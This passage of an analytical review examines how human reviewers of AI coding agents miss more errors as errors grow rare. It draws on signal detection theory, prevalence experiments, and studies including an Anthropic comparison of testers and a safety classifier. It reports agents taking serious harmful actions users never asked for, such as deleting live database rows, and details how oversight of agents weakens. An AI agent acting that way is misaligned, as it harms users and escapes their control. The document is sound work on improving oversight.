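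This can be accurate when errors are rare, such as 10 in 1,000 commands. With the cut-off at 3.3, the reviewer misses about nine errors and wrongly stops an acceptable command about once in every two such batches, for an average of 9.5 mistakes per batch. With the cut-off at 1, the reviewer misses fewer than two errors but wrongly stops 157 acceptable commands. Approving everything without looking would produce only 10 mistakes, so a reviewer with this sensitivity can do very little better if only the number of mistakes counts.

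A company usually cares more about the consequences. Let C be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should now stop a command when the odds that it is an error, multiplied by C, exceed 1, and the formula becomes:

cut-off = d′/2 + [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln C] / d′

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Ideal cut-off | Ideal miss rate | False alarm rate |
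|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.1 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2.2 | 56% | 1.6% |

When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, missing 90% of errors at 1% prevalence is far too many, and the reviewer should return to the cut-off that suited 50% prevalence. If prevalence then falls to 0.1% and the costs stay the same, the ideal miss rate rises to 56%. A steady catch rate is justified only if the cost of a miss grows about as fast as errors become rarer. Otherwise, the only way to catch more errors without many more false alarms is to improve sensitivity, for example by making errors easier to see.

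Real searchers move their criterion much less than the formula recommends when misses and false alarms are equally bad. Evans and colleagues studied radiologists in the clinic, where about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists' miss and false alarm rates there would be ideal if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. In the laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, their rates would be ideal if a miss were less than twice as bad. The radiologists were not just trying to be right as often as possible. They may have cared less about misses in the laboratory, where no patient depended on them, or they may have adjusted too little to the change in prevalence.

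Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that reward weakened the low-prevalence effect. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people collected several kinds of target and favoured the most valuable kinds, even though these were the rarest.

The consequences that influence a reviewer may not be the ones that matter to the company, though. Developers may complain about every harmless command the reviewer holds up, while a missed error harms someone else months later. A reviewer in that position could miss most rare errors while behaving quite sensibly.

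### When people widen the category instead

The main challenge to the prediction comes from experiments in which people did the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%, and participants got no feedback on their answers. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call dots blue that they would previously have called purple.

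Levari and colleagues found the same widening when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. They called it prevalence-induced concept change. A code reviewer who behaved this way might stop only dangerous deletions early in training and object to harmless renaming later. The catch rate would rise or hold steady, and false alarms would increase.

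Levari and colleagues got the same result when they cut the share of blue dots abruptly, so the change did not have to be gradual. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had each participant judge 600 dots while being told after every answer whether it was right, and 600 without that feedback. In both parts, the share of dots from the blue range was 50% for the first 200 dots, then dropped to 10% without warning.

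People became less willing to call a dot blue when they received feedback, consistent with the low-prevalence effect, and more willing when they didn't, as in the earlier experiments. Sensitivity was largely unchanged. A second experiment, in which people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results.

Lyu and colleagues explain the reversal by what people can observe about their own performance. Without feedback, people see only how often they say "yes". When that number falls, they may suspect they have become too strict and compensate by saying "yes" more often. With feedback, they also see which mistakes they make. Suppose someone misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of everything else. Out of 1,000 items, they make 80 mistakes of each kind at 50% prevalence, but 16 misses and 144 false alarms at 10% prevalence. Because nine out of ten of their mistakes at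 the lower prevalence are false alarms, they become stricter.

In the experiment with shapes, people who started with feedback did not widen the category when feedback later stopped. They seemed to keep the strict criterion they had just learned. A reviewer who trains on rare errors with immediate feedback might therefore remain strict after the training ends.

People who received feedback also sometimes failed to call even the bluest dots blue when such dots were rare. A stricter criterion should mainly affect borderline cases, so Lyu and colleagues suggest that a lower quitting threshold may cause some of these misses. They doubt that hasty key presses explain them, because people who had not yet received feedback gave the same rare answer without missing the clearest cases.

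### What experiments on search show about feedback

The widening seen when people judge single dots has proved harder to reproduce when they search a crowded display for a target. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a T among Ls in blocks with 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner at 20%. The 98 others, who received no feedback, showed no reliable difference in misses or in time spent on empty displays, but they made more false alarms when targets were rarer.

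Caruso and colleagues describe similar experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells. In both, rarity made people more conservative when they received feedback but produced no reliable shift without it. In the blood cell experiment, this was true of experts as well as novices. Lyu and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners also became more conservative only when they received feedback.

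Caruso and colleagues' own meta-analysis, published in July 2026, also examines feedback. It includes 62 comparisons of a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. The average shift towards a more conservative criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Because g is measured in standard deviations of people's scores, it isn't on the same scale as the cut-offs in the table above. For sensitivity, g was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37).

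Criterion shifts were larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer than in those that gave none, by 0.97 on the same scale (b = −0.969). The confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86, and Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such regressions, of which about one would be expected to reach significance by chance. The result is more convincing because they had predicted it and experiments that varied feedback directly support it. Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

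The meta-analysis suggests that the effect persists without feedback. Its overall average of −1.80 combines experiments with and without feedback, so if the two groups differ by about 1, those without feedback must still average a conservative shift of very roughly 0.8 or more. Several experiments described above, including those by Fleck and Mitroff, Becker and colleagues, and Dewis and colleagues, also found extra misses without feedback.

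Knowing how rare targets are may influence people in much the same way as feedback. Fleck and Mitroff displayed the prevalence level before every set of 200 trials and warned people that targets would generally be very rare, so their participants had no reason to think they were saying "no" too often. But telling people what to expect doesn't always affect how many targets they miss. Reed and colleagues gave radiologists different expectations, and the groups did not differ in how many abnormalities they missed.

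Larger gaps in prevalence also went with larger shifts, with a coefficient of −0.054 per percentage point. A comparison between 50% and 2% should therefore show a shift about 1.2 larger than one between 50% and 25%. A company can't learn much about very rare errors from this straight line. Going from 1% to 0.1% is a change of less than one percentage point, so the line predicts almost no additional shift, whereas the logarithmic curve from the phone game predicts a large increase in misses. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, so it provides little evidence about which prediction is right.

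Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which also makes the size of the average uncertain. This pattern was unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.013). Caruso and colleagues think real differences between experiments are a more likely explanation than unpublished weak results, and they doubt that missing studies would overturn the finding. However, they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons they found. The direction of the shift is well supported, but the larger studies, which found the smallest shifts, are probably a better guide to its size than the average.

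### What to expect as an agent improves

People who review an agent's work seldom learn immediately whether each approval was correct. Their situation is therefore closer to the experiments without feedback than to those with it, which suggests that misses will rise less steeply than many laboratory results imply. Levari and colleagues also reduced prevalence gradually, which resembles how errors become rarer as an agent improves.

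But reviewers may know that the agent is improving because the company says so or a dashboard shows a falling error rate. They also tend to hear more about their false alarms than their misses, because someone waiting for the result of an acceptable command can object within minutes if it is stopped, while an approved error may surface weeks later or never. If Lyu and colleagues' explanation is right, hearing mainly about false alarms should make reviewers less willing to stop commands, perhaps even less willing than full feedback would. None of these experiments tested this kind of uneven feedback, and Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback still need study.

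The effect also depends on the type of review. A reviewer who looks through a long change for a faulty line is searching, while one who sees one command at a time and judges whether it oversteps the agent's instructions is doing something closer to sorting dots. The table shows which outcome the experiments suggest in each situation.

| What the reviewer learns and does | Closest evidence | Expected result as errors become rarer |
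|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly whether each decision was right | Lyu and colleagues, and Cox, with feedback | More misses, fewer false alarms |
| Gets no feedback but knows that errors are rare | Fleck and Mitroff | More misses |
| Gets no feedback and searches long outputs | Cox without feedback; Becker and colleagues | Little change, or a modest rise in misses |
| Gets no feedback and judges borderline commands one by one | Levari and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues without feedback | Over-flagging of acceptable commands |

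Most companies probably fall between the second and third rows, so a rise in misses is more likely than a reversal. Over-flagging is most plausible where the rules are vague, because a reviewer can widen a category such as "risky" more easily than one such as "deletes a file without a backup".

A reviewer could even do both at once, objecting to more and more borderline commands that appear on their own while overlooking clear errors in long changes. The number of interventions would then hold steady, and the agent would seem to have stopped improving. A manager could discover this only by rechecking approvals as well as interventions.

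## Judging whether the findings carry over to people who review AI agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from people looking at pictures. Researchers have also studied people who check automated systems, and one recent experiment put participants in almost the same position as the coding agent's reviewer.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, so users see fewer permission prompts. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers.

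A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

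The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. With that many testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

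The experiment can't show whether rarity caused the decline, because it had no condition in which dangerous commands were common. Each tester saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones, so the result is consistent with the low-prevalence effect. But by the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen a long run of harmless commands, had got into the habit of clicking "approve", and may have been tired, and any of these could explain the decline. To separate rarity from fatigue, the vendor could have shown some testers a dangerous command every ten prompts and others none, then given both groups the same dangerous command at prompt 51.

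The decline could also come from differences between testers. The vendor didn't say in its announcement whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, testers who approve everything quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

Rarity within the session can't explain most of the misses. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on, before they had seen enough prompts to learn from the session that danger was rare, and about 95% late in the session. If early and late testers were otherwise alike, everything that built up during the session added about 12 points to the miss rate, though that was enough to remove more than two thirds of the catches.

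Some of them may have already learned from similar tools that dangerous commands are rare. Others may not have recognised the command as dangerous, or may not have cared because it did not threaten anyone's real files. They had come to do a coding task, and nobody had told them that their decisions on permission prompts were what mattered.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Without those rates, we also can't tell whether the testers were bad at recognising danger or demanded too much evidence of it. If they rejected routine commands 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users reject permission prompts, their sensitivity would be roughly 0.8 and their criterion roughly 1.5, compared with about 1.4 and 0.2 for Evans and colleagues' radiologists in the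 clinic. On that assumption, the testers were both worse than the radiologists at telling targets from non-targets and much more reluctant to object.

The comparison also favoured a product that Anthropic was announcing. The classifier is meant to block irreversible and destructive actions, so it should do best on "clearly dangerous" commands.

The company's figures from real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But if fewer than 3% of commands are errors, a perfect reviewer would also approve more than 97% of them. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So users do object to some things, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

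Many users no longer review every command. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. No one reviews commands that run this way, so a company should not count them as approvals.

### Automation that seldom fails

Psychologists studied this kind of supervision long before language models existed, often with simulated aircraft. They use the term "automation-induced complacency" for people's tendency to monitor a reliable machine poorly.

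Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work through four 30-minute sessions of simulated flight tasks. Participants did some tasks by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice when the automation failed. They detected substantially fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied over time. This suggests that people relax when a system behaves predictably. The comparison doesn't test the effect of how rare failures are, because constant reliability can be high or low.

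Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a version in which monitoring was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. If rarity alone caused misses, people should have missed failures here too, unless the failures were so easy to see that almost nobody could miss them.

Other experiments did find that people monitor reliable systems less well. In 1993, May and colleagues varied the reliability of automation and found that people detected more failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who monitored without automation.

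Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, examined automation that fails about as rarely as real equipment does. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The experiments also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired participants' monitoring. They also did worse as they gained experience with the system and when the monitoring required more thought.

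Trust may be part of the reason. As reliability rose, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which appears to cover the same two studies, also reports that people who expressed more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were poorer monitors overall. But people who watch less closely also see fewer failures, so low vigilance could produce trust as well as result from it.

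*System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* describes a more extreme case. Participants responded to alerts from a simulated medical monitoring system that had low reliability, had high reliability, or made only one error. No participant in the single-error condition rejected the incorrect alert. Because they had only one error to catch, the failure could partly be due to that particular alert being convincing.

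These experiments fit the prediction that people catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rare, at least when they have other work to do. A developer who approves commands while working on their own project is in that position. A dedicated reviewer has fewer distractions, but is probably still more likely to miss failures when they are rare. The radiologists in the clinic were reading mammograms as their main task, and still missed more cancers than they did in the laboratory. Having no other work may prevent the effect only when the failure is as easy to see as a needle in the wrong part of a gauge.

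### AI output with frequent errors

In several recent experiments, researchers planted errors in AI output and counted how many of them people caught. They generally made the errors common, so the results help show how many errors people miss when rarity has little effect.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, recruited 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten measures, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first gave each video scores from 1 to 5 on their own. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points, and kept the 26 that a viewer could clearly verify as wrong from the video. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them that errors had been planted.

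The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The overall rates give a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. The experts were therefore fairly reluctant to object, even though more than a quarter of the scores had been altered and they had already formed their own opinions.

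Dong and colleagues also report that experts rarely revised their own scores, even when they recognised that the AI was wrong. This may be reasonable, since experts who spot a bad AI score have little reason to change a good score of their own. Missing an AI error also did little harm, because the expert's original score usually stood. A reviewer who misses an agent's error has no such protection, because the approved command runs.

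*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment in which 36 people felt confident while missing a coding agent's silent defects. Each person completed six Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect, and in two it had a defect that made the checks fail with an explanatory comment. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

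Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect, but part of the extra time probably went on the repair.

The order of the tasks gives a little evidence about rarity. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit reviewers becoming suspicious after an error and relaxing after a single success. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

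Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described relaxing in this way on purpose. One checked the system's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled starting to check again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. If reviewers mostly learn about an agent's reliability from failures they notice, like that one, the errors they don't notice will do little to keep them alert.

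In the coding experiment, people fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement. But the results also showed them defects they had missed, and according to Lyu and colleagues' proposed explanation, feedback that consists mainly of misses should make people more willing to object.

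### Physicians whose AI got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, judge whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal, so disease stayed equally common as the AI got worse.

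The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate, which means the AI was leading them to give up correct answers. Answering first didn't protect them, since in the last block their final answers were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

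Schlicker and colleagues report accuracy rather than catch rates, but the two are the same in the last block. The AI was wrong about every recording there, so a physician could be right only by rejecting its recommendation. The physicians caught 58% of its errors, when guessing would have caught half. In that block, the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

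The same method doesn't work for the first block, where the AI made one error in ten recommendations. Physicians' accuracy in that block was 81%, which means they accepted about 90% of the correct recommendations if they never caught the error, and about 79% if they always caught it. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether physicians caught a larger or smaller share of errors when errors were rare. All the physicians also saw the blocks in the same order, so practice and fatigue changed along with the AI's accuracy.

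The trial is more informative about whether people notice a change in reliability. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. Physicians who fail to notice an AI getting worse may also fail to notice one getting better. If so, they would have less reason to become more conservative as its errors grew rarer, and the low-prevalence effect would be weaker. But people may adjust to a change they can't report. The physicians' average trust in the AI did fall slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

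Knowing the error rate would remove this difficulty. An AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) checked more when told that errors were more common, but this is not direct evidence about people.

The table compares how common errors were in the four recent experiments with how many people caught.

| Experiment | Share of items with an error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues: heart sounds, last block | 100% | 58% |
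| Dissanayake and colleagues: an agent's code, silent defects | 33%, plus 33% with visible failures | 39% |
| Dong and colleagues: AI scores for videos | 28% altered | 44% |
| Anthropic: an agent's commands | One command per session | 14% |

The catch rate was lowest in the experiment with the rarest errors, but the tasks differ too much for these results to show how the catch rate changes as errors become rarer. For example, a physician who guesses whether to accept an AI's diagnosis will reject half of the wrong ones, but a programmer can't fix a bug by guessing.

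The table does show that people can miss many errors even when errors are common. Volunteers who searched luggage missed only 7% of tools at 50% prevalence, so reviewers of AI output may miss far more than those volunteers did even before errors become rare. If the video experts' catch rate fell with rarity as the luggage volunteers' did, it would drop from 44% to roughly 20% when 1% of the scores were wrong. This is only an extrapolation, because none of the four experiments varied how often an AI made errors while keeping the errors equally hard to spot and measuring the share that people caught.

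### Reading an agent's work compared with searching a picture

Volunteers in a visual search usually know what they're looking for, and the display contains everything they need to decide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that someone reviewing a flexible agent has no complete list of targets. The reviewer may also need information that isn't on the screen. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if there is a backup and disastrous otherwise, but the command looks the same in both cases.

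Some errors escape because the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise them. In one video that Dong and colleagues used, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted this as essentially correct, although the AI flagged it. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Across tasks, the rate ranged from 8% to 75%. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of rarity if the agent's errors became harder to spot as they became less frequent.

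The right answer can also be a matter of opinion. When the 12 experts each scored the videos alone, their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With that much disagreement, some apparent misses will be honest differences of opinion between competent reviewers. Standards this vague also make over-flagging more likely.

An agent may also cause harm by leaving something out, such as a backup before a deletion, in which case the reviewer has no faulty item to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that AI reviewers were much worse at detecting omissions from clinical notes than added or altered facts. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors.

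Because of these differences, some explanations of the low-prevalence effect are more likely to apply to people reviewing agents. The criterion shift is the most likely to carry over, since it has appeared in tasks as different as judging dots, fingerprints and blood cells. Early quitting probably applies to long changes, which take time to read, but much less to a one-line command. Becker and colleagues' account, in which people pick out items that resemble the target at a glance, seems least relevant, because a reviewer can't spot a flawed assumption in a program by its shape.

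Unlike volunteers in a search experiment, reviewers can run the code, look up the requirements or ask the agent a question, so they have to decide how much to investigate each action. A reviewer who investigates less because recent actions were fine may miss an error that they would easily have found with more investigation. This resembles early quitting, in which a searcher stops before looking at all the evidence, but the reviewer stops before gathering it.

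Experiments may also overestimate or underestimate how well people review at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks. A developer reviewing an agent on their own project knows the code better than a paid tester and has more to lose if the agent deletes a database. But they also have deadlines and other work, and the flight experiments suggest that people are most likely to stop watching a reliable system closely when their attention is divided.

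## Calculating what an approval is worth as errors become rarer

Nobody has yet measured how reviewers' miss rate changes as an AI agent's errors become rarer. For any miss rate, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an approved action is an error.

Write p for prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. A share p of the reviewed actions are errors, and the reviewer lets a share m of those through, so the escaped error rate is pm. The remaining 1 − p are acceptable, and the reviewer lets through all but a share f of them. Approvals consist of both groups, so:

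share of approvals that hide an error = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The same calculation is easier to interpret as odds. The odds that an approved action is acceptable are:

odds after approval = (1 − p)/p × (1 − f)/m

The first factor is the odds before the review. The second, (1 − f)/m, measures how strong the approval is as evidence. It equals 1 for a reviewer who approves everything, so that reviewer's approval doesn't change the odds.

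The reported error rate is the share of reviews that end in an intervention, or p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. Epidemiologists use the same expression for the chance that an imperfect test comes back positive, as in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions*. Without false alarms, the reported error rate is p(1 − m).

The table applies these formulas to the miss rates from the 2005 luggage experiment, with no false alarms.

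| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (p) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Miss rate (m) | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 reviews | 35 | 16 | 3 |
| Share of approvals that hide an error | 6.5% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Strength of an approval as evidence | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Reported error rate | 46.5% | 8.4% | 0.7% |

In the early stage, an approval raises the odds that a command is acceptable from even to about 14 to 1. In the late stage, the odds are already 99 to 1 before review, and an approval raises them to about 330 to 1. Late approvals are more trustworthy because the agent seldom makes errors, even though the reviewer's verdict adds less.

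The agent's error rate falls 50-fold, but its reported error rate falls 66-fold. False alarms can instead make the reported rate fall less than the actual rate. With the invented false alarm rates from the first coding example (8% early and 0.9% late), the reported rate falls only 32-fold, from 50.5% to 1.6%. False alarms barely affect the strength of an approval, because 1 − f stays close to 1.

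Some reviewers' approvals are much weaker. A "no cancer" reading from the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues had a strength of about 6 in the laboratory and 2.7 in the clinic. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If they also rejected 3% of routine commands, their approvals had a strength of about 1.1, so an approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

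Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having an AI model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. This figure isn't the share of approvals that involve an error, because a session can contain many approvals and the flagged sessions were unusually suspicious.

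### Do safer agents produce noisier approvals?

As an agent gets safer, approvals become less likely to be wrong, even though the low-prevalence effect makes the reviewer miss a larger share of real errors. The reviewer in the table labels 7% of real errors as acceptable in the early stage and 30% in the late stage, which reduces the strength of each approval from 14 to 3. But errors become so much rarer that the share of approvals that hide one still falls from 6.5% to 0.3%.

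The share of approved work that contains errors rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the one by which prevalence falls. (This is exact if we measure prevalence as odds, p/(1 − p), and hold false alarms constant. For rare errors the difference is negligible.) A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a reviewer who misses 30% of errors can get at most 3.3 times worse. Once the agent's errors are more than 3.3 times rarer, the share must be lower than before, however careless the reviewer becomes. A reviewer who initially misses only 2% of errors could get 50 times worse, so the share could rise even after a large improvement in the agent.

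In the luggage experiment, the miss rate rose by a roughly fixed number of percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence. If that pattern holds, differentiating pm with respect to p shows that escaped errors increase as prevalence falls only while the miss rate is below 0.43 times that number. The limit is a miss rate of about 6% for a rise of 14 points per tenfold drop, and about 13% for a rise of 30 points. Above the limit, every further improvement in the agent reduces the number of escaped errors.

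The airport game might be an exception. The Association for Psychological Science reports a miss rate of 8% for common item types and 73% for very rare ones. If those rates applied exactly at frequencies of 1% and 0.15%, players would miss about 0.8 items of a common type per 1,000 bags and 1.1 of a rare type. But the rates are averages over groups whose typical frequencies may be much further apart. They also come from different items, so we can't use them to work out what would happen if one kind of error became rarer.

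The game illustrates that an approval can be good evidence against one kind of error and poor evidence against another. If players raised no false alarms, an "all clear" would have a strength of about 12 against a common item and 1.4 against a very rare one.

Heavier use can still raise the total number of escaped errors. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an agency makes half as many mistakes per application as before, but AI helps people submit three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the table, the company could run the late-stage agent up to five times as much as the middle-stage one without more errors escaping.

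### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 commands and finds no errors. Each review had a p(1 − m) chance of finding one, so the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p(1 − m))ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the error rate at which this chance is 5%. For large n, it is approximately:

upper bound on p = 3 / (n(1 − m))

With m = 0, this is the "rule of three" used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had the complication and n is above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that zero observed events do not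 mean zero risk.

| Miss rate | Upper bound on the error rate after 1,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed to show that the error rate is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30% | 0.43% | 4,300 |
| 86.4% | 2.2% | 22,000 |

At an error rate of 2.2%, 1,000 commands would contain about 22 errors. A reviewer who missed 86.4% of them would approve about 19, so the reviewer's record could look clean despite those errors.

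A clean record is also weaker evidence of a low error rate when the reviewer misses many errors. Suppose a company wants to know whether its agent's error rate is 0.1% or 1%. If the reviewer misses 30% of errors, finding none in 1,000 reviews is more than 500 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. That ratio falls to 3.4 if the reviewer misses 86.4% of errors.

These calculations require an estimate of the miss rate, which a clean record alone can't provide. But an absence of interventions is a warning sign. By the rule of three, a reviewer who stops nothing in 1,000 reviews probably has a false alarm rate below 0.3%. Signal detection theory then implies that a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.9, as in the first coding example, misses at least 44% of errors. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 misses at least 77%. A record with a few false alarms and no real errors is therefore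 more reassuring than one with no interventions.

Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free from a disease, because their tests miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that testing a sample can never prove a prevalence of zero. Instead, vets choose a low "design prevalence" and calculate the probability that their tests would find nothing if the disease were that common. They usually assume no false positives, because they investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. A manager who rechecks every intervention can make the same assumption.

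Meletis and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what counts as a case, which population and period the claim covers, and what the design prevalence is. The period is especially important for a learning agent. If the 1,000 clean reviews are spread evenly over ten versions of the agent, only 100 of them concern the latest version. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, that version's error rate could be as high as 4.2%.

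The formula also assumes that errors are independent. But infected animals tend to be on the same farms, and an agent that has misunderstood a task may make several errors in one session. Checking a thousand commands from 20 sessions may therefore reveal much less about the agent than checking a thousand each from a different session.

If the reviewer finds errors, a company can still correct for those the reviewer missed. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, on a disease caused by tapeworm larvae, adjusts the upper bound on prevalence for both missed infections and false positives. Suppose a reviewer with a 30% miss rate finds seven real errors in 1,000 commands. The best estimate of the agent's error rate is then 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 per 1,000, and the 95% upper bound is about 19 per 1,000.

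### How long is it worth checking?

Reviewers partly choose their own miss rate by deciding how long to check. In the first table, the late-stage reviewer catches one error in every 143 reviews, while the early-stage reviewer catches one in about every two reviews. At 30 seconds per review, catching an error takes more than an hour in the late stage and about a minute in the early one. As errors become rarer, the time spent checking could eventually be worth more than the damage it prevents.

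Solomon Lijo, an independent researcher, models this trade-off in *Counting the Bandages*. A reviewer checks a draft that contains at most one important error. If there is one, it takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of still having missed it after V minutes is:

m = e^(−V/κ)

Repairing a caught error takes R minutes, and a missed error takes c minutes of somebody's time later. The reviewer chooses V to minimise the expected total time, V + p[(1 − m)R + mc].

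To see when the reviewer should stop, consider the value of one more minute. The chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer would still have missed is pm, and one more minute finds such an error with a probability of about 1/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes. The extra minute is worthwhile as long as pm(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, so the reviewer should stop when pm has fallen to:

p† = κ/(c − R)

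Since pm is also the escaped error rate, errors escape at the rate p† for any agent whose p starts above p†. Checking takes κ ln(p/p†) minutes, which is longer for a worse agent because the reviewer has to bring a higher risk down to the same level. If p is already below p†, checking isn't worth the time it takes, and every error escapes.

Setting pm equal to p† gives the implied miss rate:

m = p†/p

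In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and dealing with it later takes 600, so p† is about 0.85%.

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Implied miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 1.7% | 8.5 |
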